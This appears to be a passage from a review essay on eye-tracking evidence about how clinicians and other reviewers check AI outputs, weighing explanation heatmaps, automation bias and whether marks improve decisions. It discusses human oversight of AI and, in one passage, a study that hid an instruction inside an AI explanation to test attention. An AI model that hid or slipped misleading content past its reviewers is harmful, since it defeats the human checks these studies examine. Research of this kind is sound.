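Heatmaps look similar to soft highlighting but may not share its advantages. Soft highlighting shows how likely each place is to contain a target, whereas an explanation heatmap shows only how much each place influenced the output. A label in the corner of an image can influence the output even though it is unlikely to contain a nodule. Developers also usually stretch the colours so that the highest value in each map is bright red, which makes a weak and uncertain finding look as definite as a strong one. Heatmaps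 can also hide evidence that a box would leave visible, such as the faint edge of a nodule.

### The same map in the wrong place

The misplaced boxes in the chocolate experiments are the closest anyone has come to testing a false map while tracking gaze. A study of explanation maps could use three versions of each X-ray: one with no map, one with the true map, and one with the true map moved to the same height on the opposite lung. The moved map would differ from the true one only in the anatomy underneath. Its colours, size and brightness would be the same, so it should attract the eye just as strongly.

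Suppose the film has a suspicious shadow in the left lung and nothing unusual at the same height on the right. The radiologists divide their dwell time as follows, using invented numbers, and spend the remainder on the rest of the film.

| Display | Share of dwell time on the shadow | Share on the matching place in the right lung |
|---|---|---|
| No map | 20% | 8% |
| True map, over the shadow | 34% | 7% |
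| Same map, moved to the right lung | 13% | 22% |

With no map, the shadow gets 12 points more dwell time than the matching place, which is the effect of relevance. The map adds 14 points whether it is over the shadow (34 minus 20) or ordinary lung (22 minus 8), so in this example its effect doesn't depend on what is underneath. The moved map also takes 7 points away from the shadow, which is the loss for an unmarked target. Researchers who tested only the true map would find 34% of the dwell time in the marked area and might conclude that the map predicted all of it.

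Real radiologists might behave differently. If the moved map raised looking at the right lung only from 8% to 10%, that would mean they glanced at the mark, saw healthy lung and went back to searching. The true map's 14 extra points would then depend on the mark covering something worth examining. Measuring time to first fixation would help, since a mark might draw the eye quickly to a place with nothing to examine but fail to keep it there.

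The study would also need films on which the radiologists know the marks are random, to separate capture from deliberate checking. The chocolate experiments had no such condition.

Half of the radiologists should see the films with maps first, and the other half should see them without maps first, which would avoid the main weakness of the X-ray study. Moving a map to the opposite lung can put it over the heart, where a nodule would be less plausible, so another patient's map for the same finding may work better for those films. Misplaced maps also have to be uncommon, or the radiologists will learn to ignore all the maps. Each radiologist would then see only a few misplaced maps, so the study would need many more than three radiologists.

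## Do reviewers look harder when the AI is wrong?

Reviewers tend to look longer when the AI is wrong or when they disagree with it. Experiments with intensive-care doctors, pharmacists, chest X-ray readers and dermatologists all found some increase. One would expect this if people deliberately check AI outputs rather than just follow conspicuous marks. But the intensive-care doctors spent most of the extra time looking at the AI's advice rather than the patient's data. In the other experiments, the cases where the AI was wrong may have been harder to begin with.

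None of these experiments used a heatmap. The dermatologists' AI came closest, since it outlined regions of the image. The results are therefore better evidence about how reviewers check AI outputs in general than about explanation maps.

### Unsafe doses in intensive care

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) put doctors in a mock intensive-care ward with a mannequin for a patient, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and prescribed hourly doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A large screen then showed doses presented as an AI's recommendations, and the doctors could change their prescriptions. The researchers had made up the recommendations, of which four were safe and two were dangerously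 high or low.

The screen also showed four explanations: how much better the AI rated its dose than the alternatives, how it predicted the dose would change the risk of death, which five pieces of patient data had influenced it most, and which three past cases had mattered most in its training. If explanations help doctors catch bad advice, doctors should look at them more when the advice is unsafe.

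The 19 doctors with usable gaze recordings fixated on the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe scenarios and 704 times in safe ones. They fixated on each explanation about 94 times in unsafe scenarios and 75 times in safe ones. Nagendran and colleagues attribute the increase almost entirely to the recommendation itself. They found no clear increase for the explanations but note that the sample was too small to detect one.

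If each of the four explanations drew 19 more fixations on average, together they account for 76 of the 258 extra fixations, or about 30%. Fixations on the explanations rose by 25%, compared with about 45% for the rest of the screen. These averages are too uncertain to show whether the doctors used the explanations to check the advice or ignored them.

The doctors also had little to gain from studying the explanations, because the explanations for any one patient were the same whether the dose was safe or unsafe.

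After the experiment, the doctors rated how useful the explanations were, and the ratings didn't correlate with how often they had looked at them. They rated explanations in general 3.2 out of 4, but the explanation with past cases only 1.4. Yet they looked at that explanation the most of the four relative to the space it took up in their view, about six times as much as expected by chance. It also had the most text, and people can spend a long time looking at an explanation because it is slow to read.

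### Rejecting advice without looking back

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports what the doctors decided in the same experiment, so the two papers don't provide independent evidence. Eye tracking worked for 19 of the 38 doctors, and the gaze analysis covers only those 19. Senior doctors made up 55% of the full group but only 32% of those with gaze data, so the gaze results come mainly from junior doctors.

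Festor and colleagues asked the doctors whether they would stop the AI's recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out automatically. The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92% when it includes cases where the doctor asked for a senior colleague's opinion. The researchers assume that the colleague would probably have rejected the advice.

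After seeing unsafe advice, the doctors didn't look significantly more at the chart, the monitor or the patient than they did after safe advice. Festor and colleagues conclude that there was no outward sign that the doctors wanted to "debug" the recommendation. But the doctors had just assessed the patient and chosen their own doses. They could reject a very different recommendation by comparing it with their own dose, which would barely affect where they looked.

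The doctors also checked by asking for a second opinion, which an eye tracker can't record. These requests rose from 40% before the doctors saw any advice to 57% after they saw unsafe advice.

The extra fixations on the recommendation may partly reflect the procedure. In one of each doctor's two unsafe scenarios, the nurse tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind after the decision. If the fixation counts include that conversation, some of the increase came from doctors standing near the screen for longer. The number of fixations was not strongly related to how much the doctors changed their doses in response to the advice.

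A radiologist who forms an opinion before seeing the AI's finding could likewise reject it from memory. Someone who sees the film and the finding together has no earlier opinion to compare the finding with, so they must look for the evidence.

### Going back to the picture

People who see the evidence and the AI's answer together look at the evidence longer when the answer is wrong. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 30 pharmacists compare photographs of filled pill bottles with reference images of the medicine. Each pharmacist did 100 checks with AI advice and 100 without, while webcam software tracked their gaze. The AI was right in 79% of the checks. When it was wrong, the pharmacists looked at the photograph of the bottle for a median of 1.30 seconds, compared with 0.81 when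 it was right, and at the reference image for a median of 0.54 seconds, compared with 0.41.

Tsai and colleagues interpret the shorter looks with correct advice as support for automation bias, which means following an automated recommendation without seeking or weighing contrary evidence. That may be part of the explanation, but the errors came from a real model that is normally right about 98% of the time, and the researchers deliberately included more of its mistakes. Such a model probably fails on difficult pictures, such as those where the lettering on the pills is hard to read. Pharmacists would need longer for those pictures even without an AI. The checks without AI used different medicines, so we can't tell from them how much longer.

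Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, tested whether an explanation could encourage people to go back to the image. The 56 participants, all medical students or doctors, judged whether each of 24 chest X-rays showed fluid around the lung. The AI's advice was wrong on six of them. Half the participants could press a button to open a card with a place to check on the X-ray and the signs to look for there. The card contained no heatmap and no diagnosis of its own.

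| Readings with wrong advice | Without the card | With the card |
|---|---|---|
| Moves of the gaze between advice and image | 6.04 | 8.52 |
| Moves per second | 0.91 | 1.09 |
| Dwell time on the image | 4.26 s | 5.12 s |
| Rejected the wrong advice | 51.2% | 56.5% |
| Accepted it with no recorded checking action | 37.5% | 31.0% |

Participants who could open the card looked back and forth between the advice and the image more often, and looked at the image for longer, than those who couldn't. Both differences were smaller when the advice was right. According to Han and colleagues' statistical model, even participants without the card looked at the image about 30% longer when the advice was wrong.

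However, when the advice was wrong, participants spent about 65% of their reading time on the image, with or without the card. Dividing the number of moves by the moves per second gives a reading time of about 6.6 seconds without the card and 7.8 seconds with it, so participants with the card spent longer on everything, including the image.

This makes the result weaker evidence of a targeted check, but the extra 0.86 seconds could still reflect checking, because someone who takes another second to check the advice may well divide that second in the usual way. The faster switching is more direct evidence that reviewers compared the advice with the film, but the difference in speed was only just statistically significant, and it wasn't reliably larger when the advice was wrong.

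It is also unclear how much the card itself contributed. The figures for accepted and rejected advice imply that participants with the card took a recorded checking action in only 37.5% of the readings with wrong advice. These actions included opening the card, zooming in and inspecting part of the film, so the card stayed closed in most of these readings. The card may have had a large effect when people opened it, or just seeing the button for opening it may have reminded people that the advice needed checking.

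The two groups may also have differed from the start. Fifteen of the 28 people with the card were medical students, compared with 11 of the 28 without it, and less experienced readers may look longer with or without the card.

The difference in rejections is about nine out of 168 readings in each group, and Han and colleagues don't treat it as an improvement in performance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured decisions but didn't track gaze. Its participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. Explanations made people more likely to follow the advice in general, and this effect didn't reliably depend on whether the advice was right. Those explanations were in ordinary language, whereas Han's card sent people back to the film. A card like Han's might therefore do better, but the difference between 51.2% and 56.5% is too small to show that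 it does.

A more basic problem with comparing right and wrong advice is that every participant saw the same six films with wrong advice, and those films may have been more ambiguous than the other 18. Han and colleagues adjusted for a difficulty rating, which they describe as coarse. The labels also came from a public dataset, not from an independent diagnosis for the experiment. If one of the six labels was mistaken, a sixth of the readings with "wrong" advice actually had correct advice.

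The difference between the groups is harder to dismiss because both saw the same films. But a card that names a place to check may add more looking time on an ambiguous film than on a clear one, whether or not the advice is right.

### When dermatologists disagreed with the AI

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) asked 76 dermatologists to each diagnose 16 magnified images of skin lesions, all either melanomas or harmless moles. The dermatologists first saw the images with the AI's diagnoses. At least two weeks later, they saw the same images and diagnoses with explanations that named typical features of melanomas or moles and outlined where the AI had detected them.

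Gaze was recorded with a webcam for some dermatologists and with eye-tracking glasses for others. The table gives the average number of fixations per image.

| Tracker and phase | Agreed with the AI | Disagreed with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Webcam, no explanation | 8.2 | 13.4 |
| Webcam, explanation | 9.8 | 17.1 |
| Glasses, no explanation | 19.4 | 24.9 |
| Glasses, explanation | 22.6 | 28.7 |
| Both combined, no explanation | 14.2 | 19.6 |
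| Both combined, explanation | 16.7 | 22.7 |

The combined figures come from 753 readings in each phase, about as many as 47 dermatologists would produce, so the gaze results don't cover all 76. But both trackers show the same pattern, and the differences are too large to be due to chance alone.

Dermatologists made more fixations when they disagreed with the AI than when they agreed, and the explanations barely changed this gap. In the combined figures, it was 5.4 fixations without explanations and 6.0 with them. The explanations added two or three fixations whether or not the dermatologist agreed, probably because there was more on the screen to read. Fixations were counted over the whole reading, so the extra ones could have been on the lesion, the AI's diagnosis or the explanation.

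Disagreement also doesn't mean that the AI was wrong. There were only two possible diagnoses, so whenever a dermatologist and the AI disagreed, exactly one of them was right. When they agreed, they were both right or both wrong, so any difference in their overall accuracy must come from the disagreements. The AI's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on melanomas and on moles) was 86.5% on the set from which the study's images came. The dermatologists scored 79.9% without explanations and 82.7% with them. If the AI did about as well on the study's images as on the whole set, it was right in more than half of the disagreements. Many of the dermatologists' extra fixations would then have come before they rejected correct advice.

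In cases where the AI was wrong, Chanda and colleagues compared only the phases with and without explanations and found no significant difference. That comparison can't show whether dermatologists looked harder when the AI was wrong than when it was right.

The rise in accuracy is also hard to attribute to the explanations. The phase with explanations always came second, so practice or memory of the images could have helped. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

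### Hard cases and long looks

Difficult cases could produce the same pattern without anyone checking the AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that dermatologists make 12 fixations on every easy image and 24 on every hard one, regardless of the AI's diagnosis. They disagree with the AI on 5 of 100 easy images and on 25 of 100 hard ones. Disagreements then average 22 fixations:

$$\frac{5 \times 12 + 25 \times 24}{30} = 22$$

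Agreements average 17.3. The gap is close to the real one, although disagreeing had no effect on anyone's gaze.

Chanda and colleagues' data suggest that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. They scored an image as harder the more the dermatologists' diagnoses differed. This score's correlation with the number of fixations was only 0.14 without explanations and 0.01 with them, whereas in the invented example difficulty alone determines the number of fixations. But an image that dermatologists disagree about need not be difficult for each of them, so the score may miss much of what slows down one person on one image.

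Differences between dermatologists could also contribute. Those with less experience made more fixations. If they also disagreed with the AI more often, they would raise the average for disagreements even if they looked just as long when they agreed. Comparing each dermatologist's disagreements with their own agreements would control for this.

In studies without AI, people often look longer when they make a mistake. In *Examining the Visual Search Behaviour of Experts*, experts graded photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. On images with mild damage, their dwell times averaged 1.12 seconds when they gave the wrong grade and 0.99 seconds when they gave the right one. *A systematic review of eye-tracking technology in electrocardiogram interpretation research* describes one study in which people read heart traces more accurately when they dwelt longer on the abnormal parts, and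 another in which the more accurate readers made fewer fixations and finished sooner. Time spent looking at relevant evidence is therefore a better sign of checking than total looking time.

### The same case with a right and a wrong suggestion

One experiment avoided most of these problems by showing different people the same cases with different suggestions. Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2024), in *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses*, had 19 trainee doctors diagnose 12 written cases. Each case included a diagnosis that supposedly came from a colleague, not an AI. About half the trainees saw the correct diagnosis for a given case, and the others saw a plausible wrong one. Case difficulty alone therefore couldn't explain any difference in how long the two groups looked.

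Before the experiment, two doctors marked the details in each case that pointed only to the correct diagnosis or only to the wrong one. One case described a woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. The suggested diagnosis was either appendicitis or the correct one, a twisted ovary.

| Suggestion and final diagnosis | Readings | Dwell time on details for the correct diagnosis | Dwell time on details for the wrong diagnosis | Total time |
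|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right suggestion, right diagnosis | 64 | 4.0 s | 3.2 s | 69 s |
| Right suggestion, wrong diagnosis | 48 | 3.9 s | 3.4 s | 68 s |
| Wrong suggestion, right diagnosis | 22 | 6.3 s | 2.8 s | 86 s |
| Wrong suggestion, wrong diagnosis | 88 | 3.9 s | 2.5 s | 71 s |

Trainees who corrected a wrong suggestion spent over 50% longer on the details that pointed to the right diagnosis than those who got the case wrong after the same kind of suggestion. Their total time was only about 20% longer, and they spent little extra time on the details that supported the wrong diagnosis, so they weren't just reading everything more slowly. This looks more like targeted checking than any result from the AI experiments, though it's unclear whether the extra time led them to the right diagnosis or came after they had begun to doubt the suggestion.

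There are only 22 such readings and, based on the accuracy in each case, 14 came from four of the 12 cases. If the passages about the correct diagnosis were longer in those four cases, they would take longer to read. Staal and colleagues included the case in their statistical model, which should remove some of this effect but perhaps not all. They also accepted eye-tracker errors of up to about four centimetres on the screen, which could place some fixations on the wrong line of text. Such errors would be more likely to hide a difference than to create one.

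In the other 88 readings with a wrong suggestion, the trainees got the diagnosis wrong and looked at the telling details no longer than trainees who had received the right suggestion. A wrong suggestion alone was therefore not enough to make trainees look harder.

This is a problem for any system that would use gaze to decide when a reviewer needs help. Chanda and colleagues suggest that an AI interface could offer more explanation when it detects hesitation or unusually long fixations. In Staal's experiment, a system that responded to long looks at the telling details would mostly have helped trainees who were already correcting the mistake, because those about to get the diagnosis wrong didn't look at these details for long.

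## Does looking at the evidence lead to better decisions?

In Staal's experiment, trainees who corrected a wrong suggestion had looked longer at the details that pointed to the right diagnosis. If looking at those details helped them, a display that gets people to look at the right details should improve their decisions. The case for showing explanation maps to reviewers likewise assumes that they will look at the marked place, notice whether the evidence there supports the AI's output, and decide better as a result.

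Marks change where people look, but they lead much less reliably to better decisions, because people can look straight at the evidence without recognising it, or recognise it and still decide wrongly. In most experiments, adding an explanation map does little to improve accuracy once people have seen the AI's answer. Maps help mainly in tasks where the hard part is knowing which place matters.

### Looking at a nodule and missing it

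Radiologists in Kundel and Nodine's X-ray study missed nodules in three ways. Radiology researchers call these search errors (the eyes never reach the nodule), recognition errors (the eyes reach it but the radiologist doesn't pick it out) and decision errors (the radiologist picks it out but wrongly dismisses it). Only a minority of the misses were search errors.

A mark on the nodule can prevent a search error by getting the radiologist to look there. It may also prevent a recognition error, since the radiologist now knows that the AI flagged something there. But in a decision error, the radiologist has already considered the spot and judged it harmless, so the mark shows only that the AI disagrees. Even perfect marks would therefore prevent many decision errors only if radiologists deferred to the AI, and deferring is harmful when the AI is wrong.

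Researchers disagree about how long a look has to last to count as recognition. Kundel and Nodine used a threshold of 600 milliseconds, but Brunyé and colleagues describe another study that used 1,000. If a radiologist looks at a nodule for 800 milliseconds and doesn't report it, the miss is a decision error under the first threshold and a recognition error under the second. Longer looks don't reliably mean better judgement. Manning and colleagues found that radiologists typically looked longer at spots they wrongly reported as abnormal than at those they reported correctly.

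A miss can also come from a change in what people are willing to report. Radiologists who find one abnormality sometimes fail to report a second, an effect usually called "satisfaction of search". According to Brunyé and colleagues, later experiments found that detecting one lung nodule changed how willing radiologists were to report others but didn't impair their detection, although the effect's name suggests that radiologists stop looking. An AI's mark could similarly affect the reporting of unmarked nodules, and gaze data alone wouldn't reveal this.

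Sending clinicians back to parts of an image they have already looked at can improve their decisions. The best evidence is an experiment in which Kundel, Nodine and Krupinski showed clinicians the parts of an image on which they had tended to focus. The clinicians reviewed those parts again, and their decisions improved. Since they had already looked there, the improvement probably came from correcting errors of recognition or decision. Those parts were chosen from the clinicians' own gaze, so the experiment can't show whether a model's explanation map would work as well.

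### Following a faulty aid with the evidence in view

Automation bias can involve either failing to seek contrary evidence or failing to weigh it. An eye tracker can detect a failure to seek evidence, because the person never looks at it. But someone who fails to weigh the evidence may look at it for as long as a careful reviewer does.

Research on people who supervise automated equipment has found that they can look at information that contradicts a faulty automated aid and still follow the aid. In one series of laboratory experiments, participants monitored a simulated life support system that ran by itself, and stepped in when something went wrong, helped by an automated aid that diagnosed the fault. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) and *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch,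 2012) both discuss such aids.

An operator might look at a reading that contradicts the aid and still follow the aid for at least two reasons. The operator may not take in what the reading means, and would then need some reason to think about it, such as having to state what it implies. Or the operator may understand the reading but trust the aid more, and would then need better information about when the aid is wrong. Making the reading more conspicuous would do little in either case.

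According to Parasuraman and Manzey's review, complacency, the related habit of checking an automated system too little, appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. In most of the experiments on reviewers, people saw one image at a time and had no other tasks, so the results may underestimate complacency in a busy hospital.

Experiencing an aid's failures helps people guard against them, but perhaps only against failures of the same kind. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people to work with an alarm that also diagnosed faults. Some experienced the alarm missing faults during training, while others were only told that it might fail. Those who had experienced misses relied less on the alarm and made fewer omission errors, which are failures to act when the aid gives no warning. They made as many commission errors,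 which means acting on a wrong diagnosis, as the others did. The sample was small, but the result makes sense, because people can't learn from a missed fault whether to believe the alarm's diagnoses. Similarly, a radiologist who learns that an AI misses nodules may search the unmarked parts of the lung more carefully without becoming more sceptical of the nodules it marks.

### What the map adds to the answer

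An AI's answer can change a decision without any explanation, so comparing an explained AI with no AI can't show what the explanation contributed. The radiologists in the mammography study by Gommers and colleagues had the AI's scores as well as its marks. The results also depend on how often the AI is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. In such a study, anything that makes people follow the advice more often will raise their accuracy, even a persuasive explanation with no useful content.

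*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 experiments in which people used explanation maps made from real image models. Of the 47 that included a comparison without explanations, 26 reported some benefit from the maps, 33 reported at least one null result, and 14 reported some harm. The counts overlap because one experiment can have several results.

These counts show that benefits are far from guaranteed, but they don't show how large the effects were. Müller warns against reading too much into the counts. Only about half of the 68 experiments reported any statistical analysis of people's performance, so some of the benefits and harms may be due to chance. At least 62% of the experiments used laypeople, and only about 9% used experts in the subject of the images.

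Another way to isolate the effect of an explanation is to show it after the AI's prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans in three stages. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with an explanation map as well. The last increase was small enough to be due to chance. The map came from SmoothGrad, which averages the derivative maps of many slightly altered copies of an image.

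In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) used the same approach with 27 students and also measured confidence. The students solved puzzles by working out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. They answered once alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. The explanation was an occlusion heatmap in one block of puzzles and a written explanation in the other.

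| Stage | Correct answers | Confidence, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made the students more accurate but no more confident. After they saw the explanation, their confidence rose but their accuracy did not. A reviewer whose confidence rises in this way is probably less likely to ask for a second opinion. But the explanation may not have caused the rise, because it always came last. People may become surer of an answer just by considering it a third time, and no group did that without an explanation. The figures also combine heatmaps with written explanations, so they don't isolate the effect of the heatmaps.

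In the follow-up experiment, Cohen and colleagues tested heatmaps, written explanations and the AI's probabilities for each option separately. They divided 100 students into five groups of 20 and gave each student ten hard puzzles. Students without AI got 24.6% right. The other four groups saw the AI's answer, either alone or with one of the three additions, and got between 53.5% and 60.5% right. The differences between these four groups could be due to chance, but with groups this small, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from the additions. The AI was right on six of the ten puzzles, so students with AI did about as well as if they had accepted all its answers.

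### When the answer is wrong

Average accuracy may be the wrong thing to measure if an explanation is meant to prevent rare but serious mistakes. Regulators have called for explanations partly as a safeguard against errors by AI models. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether explanations provide this safeguard, with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states.

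The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They assessed two patients without AI and six with it. A standard model made the predictions for three of the six, and the predictions for the other three were systematically biased. About half the clinicians also saw image explanations. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

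| Change from 73.0%, in percentage points | Prediction only | Prediction and image explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the explanations recovered about two of the eleven points of accuracy lost, and that gain could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the experiment can't rule out a useful benefit. But even a gain of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians about four points less accurate than they were without AI. The explanations also seem to have helped about as much with the standard model as with the biased one, whereas an effective safeguard would help mostly when the model was wrong.

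Jabbour and colleagues didn't track gaze, so it's unclear why the explanations didn't help. The clinicians may have barely looked at them, looked without noticing anything odd, or noticed and trusted the prediction anyway. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour told Michigan Medicine that clinicians need better tools that explain a model's decisions in a way they can understand. Clearer explanations would help if the problem was understanding, but not if the clinicians didn't look at them.

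Cohen and colleagues found a similar result with the staged puzzles. When the AI was wrong, students got about 34% of the puzzles right after seeing its answer, and the same share after seeing the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell from 65% to 62% after they saw the explanation. There is no sign that explanations helped the students catch mistakes, but the sample is too small to rule out a modest effect.

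Explanations can still change people's minds. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a prediction, saw the AI's suggestion, and then chose again. Some saw no explanation, while others saw how much each fact about the student had influenced the suggestion, shown as coloured highlighting in the data table, a bar chart or text.

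When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong, so they could tell good suggestions from bad ones to some extent. Compared with no explanation, the odds of switching were 6.5 times as high with the text and 4.9 times as high with the bar chart. Highlighting, the closest of the three to an explanation map, had no clear effect.

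The text explanations seem to have persuaded people without helping them judge whether the AI was right. Among participants with no experience of AI, those who read the text switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong. However, Spillner and colleagues collected the data on text and bar charts in a second round, using a different AI with the same accuracy. The new AI's mistakes may have been more believable, so the explanations may not be the only reason for the difference between formats.

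Many participants also paid little attention to the explanations. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one explanation telling people to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of those who had passed an ordinary attention check didn't follow it. But this was the easiest case in the set, and the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so they had little reason to read on. When the AI disagreed, people took nearly twice as long over their second decision. A reviewer who only glances at the AI's output may be just as quick to accept a wrong answer that looks right at first, and an explanation won't help if they don't read it.

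### Finding the place and judging it

Maps do better in some tasks than these results suggest. Müller's review groups the experiments by task, which explains more of the variation in results than the explanation method does.

| What people had to do | Did explanation maps help? |
|---|---|
| Detect that a model relies on the wrong feature | Usually |
| Learn to tell similar categories apart, with maps as feedback during training | Yes |
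| Work out why a model confuses two similar categories | No |
| Classify everyday objects | Not convincingly |
| Classify medical or sonar images as an expert | Usually not |

Maps helped when knowing *where* a model found its evidence was enough to solve the problem. If a diagnosis depends on a label in the corner of an X-ray, the location alone shows that something is wrong. A learner who can't tell two birds apart may only need to know which part of the bird to compare. But in one experiment Müller describes, people had to estimate the age of a face. They probably already knew where to look, but they lacked a way to turn wrinkles into a number of years. Maps didn't help them, and distorting the maps didn't change their accuracy.

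Maps should also help reviewers find nodules, since that is a problem of location. Müller had to leave the relevant experiments on finding targets out of her review because they didn't separate the effect of the map from the effect of the AI's answer. Her own chocolate factory experiments did separate them, though with hand-placed boxes. In the harder experiment, a box on the fault almost eliminated errors. The review may therefore underestimate how much a correct mark can help when the target is hard to find. Gaze can also serve as the mark. Brunyé and colleagues describe an experiment in which novice radiographers found lung nodules better after watching someone else's eye movements over the X-ray. This worked even when the eye movements came from another novice, as long as that novice had found the nodule.

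An explanation map can show a radiologist where to look, but it doesn't help the radiologist decide what the marked spot is. If an AI mistakes a blood vessel seen end-on for a nodule, a faithful map would mark the vessel just as it would mark a real nodule.

A map is evidence that an output is right only if maps for right and wrong outputs tend to look different. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of an AI's findings are right. The map marks a plausible spot for 95% of the right findings and 90% of the wrong ones. Before seeing the map, the odds that a finding is right are 4 to 1. After seeing a plausible map, they are

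$$4 \times \frac{0.95}{0.90} \approx 4.2$$

which means that the chance of the finding being right has risen from 80% to about 81%. An implausible map is more informative, because 5% of right findings and 10% of wrong ones have one. It halves the odds to 2 to 1 and lowers the chance to 67%. The radiologist should therefore treat an odd map as a warning but take almost no reassurance from a sensible one.

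Müller cites evidence that people tend to infer that the AI is right when the map marks an informative area. Müller also cites several experiments in which maps made people agree with the AI more often without making them more accurate. In one medical experiment, maps improved diagnosis when a disease was present but led doctors to diagnose it in healthy patients. Better maps might make this worse, since in another experiment well-placed maps led people to agree with the AI whether or not it was right.

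A reviewer may judge the spot better with an explanation that also shows what the model found there. For example, it could show earlier X-rays with similar spots that turned out to be nodules or vessels, so that the radiologist can compare them with the marked spot. In most comparisons Müller reviewed, people did better with examples than with maps. Showing both the location and what the model found there worked better than a standard map in every study that tried it. These results call for some caution because researchers often design such experiments to show off a new method. The intensive-care doctors in Nagendran's study also gave low ratings to past cases as explanations.

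Written explanations can also describe what a model did with the evidence. In a third experiment by Cohen and colleagues, students answered verbal logic questions from a law school admission test. Those who saw the AI's written explanations got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answers. Written explanations hadn't helped with the visual puzzles, and Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because people had to translate the words back into shapes. But the AI models and the quality of the explanations also differed between the experiments.

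### Testing whether gaze carries the effect

Suppose a map does improve decisions. Gaze mediates the improvement if the map changes where people look and that change leads them to decide better. The map could also affect decisions in other ways, for instance by making the AI seem more trustworthy. These effects can work in opposite directions, as in this invented example with 100 wrong AI findings:

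| Display | Looked at the telling evidence | Noticed the problem | Rejected the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's finding, no map | 70 | 35 | 28 |
| AI's finding with map | 95 | 40 | 24 |

Without the map, half of the reviewers who look at the evidence notice the problem, and 80% of those who notice it reject the finding. The map leads another 25 reviewers to look, but only briefly, and just five of them notice the problem. The map also makes the AI seem more credible, so only 60% of those who notice the problem now reject the finding. If the rate had stayed at 80%, 32 reviewers would have rejected it.

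Let $R(d, g)$ be the number of rejections with display $d$ and gaze $g$, where 1 means with the map and 0 means without it. The total effect of the map then splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{R(1,1) - R(0,0)}_{24-28\,=\,-4} = \underbrace{R(0,1) - R(0,0)}_{\text{through gaze: } 32-28\,=\,+4} + \underbrace{R(1,1) - R(0,1)}_{\text{other routes: } 24-32\,=\,-8}$$

An eye-tracking study would find that the map worked, because more people looked at the evidence, but a study of decisions would find that it did harm. Both would be right, and reconciling them would require estimating $R(0,1)$, which nobody can observe directly. This is the number of rejections there would be if people looked as they do with the map but didn't see the map.

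If reviewers are randomly assigned to see the map or not, and all of them see the AI's answer, any overall difference in gaze or decisions comes from the map. But they aren't randomly assigned to look at the evidence. Skilled radiologists may look at the right place and also decide well for other reasons, which would make looking seem more useful than it is. Hard cases can make it seem less useful. Participants in Spillner's study were right 75% of the time when they took less than two seconds over their final choice, and 67% of the time when they took more than 20. This is probably because they took longer over the cases they found difficult, not because thinking for longer made them worse.

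Researchers would therefore need to change where people look without showing them the map. One way is to briefly flash a faint light on the relevant evidence. Brunyé and colleagues note that such a flash can direct attention to part of a scene. If the flash makes people look at the evidence as much as the map does, and their decisions improve by the same amount, gaze probably explains the map's benefit. If they look more but their decisions don't improve, gaze probably doesn't explain it. The flash might also suggest that the place is important, so some trials should have flashes at irrelevant places.

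The mark does not always cover the decisive evidence, so experts would have to decide beforehand which parts of each image could settle the question, as two doctors did for the written cases in Staal's experiment. The researchers would also need to measure what reviewers notice separately from where they look. They could ask reviewers to point out the evidence for their decision, but only after they have made it, because asking earlier might make them look more carefully.

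The experiment would also have to be large. In the example, the effect through gaze is a rise in rejections from 28% to 32%. Han's experiment had 168 readings of wrong outputs in each group, but researchers would need about 2,000 in each to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, even if every reading were independent.

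## Do the findings carry over to reviewers of text, code and plans written by AI?

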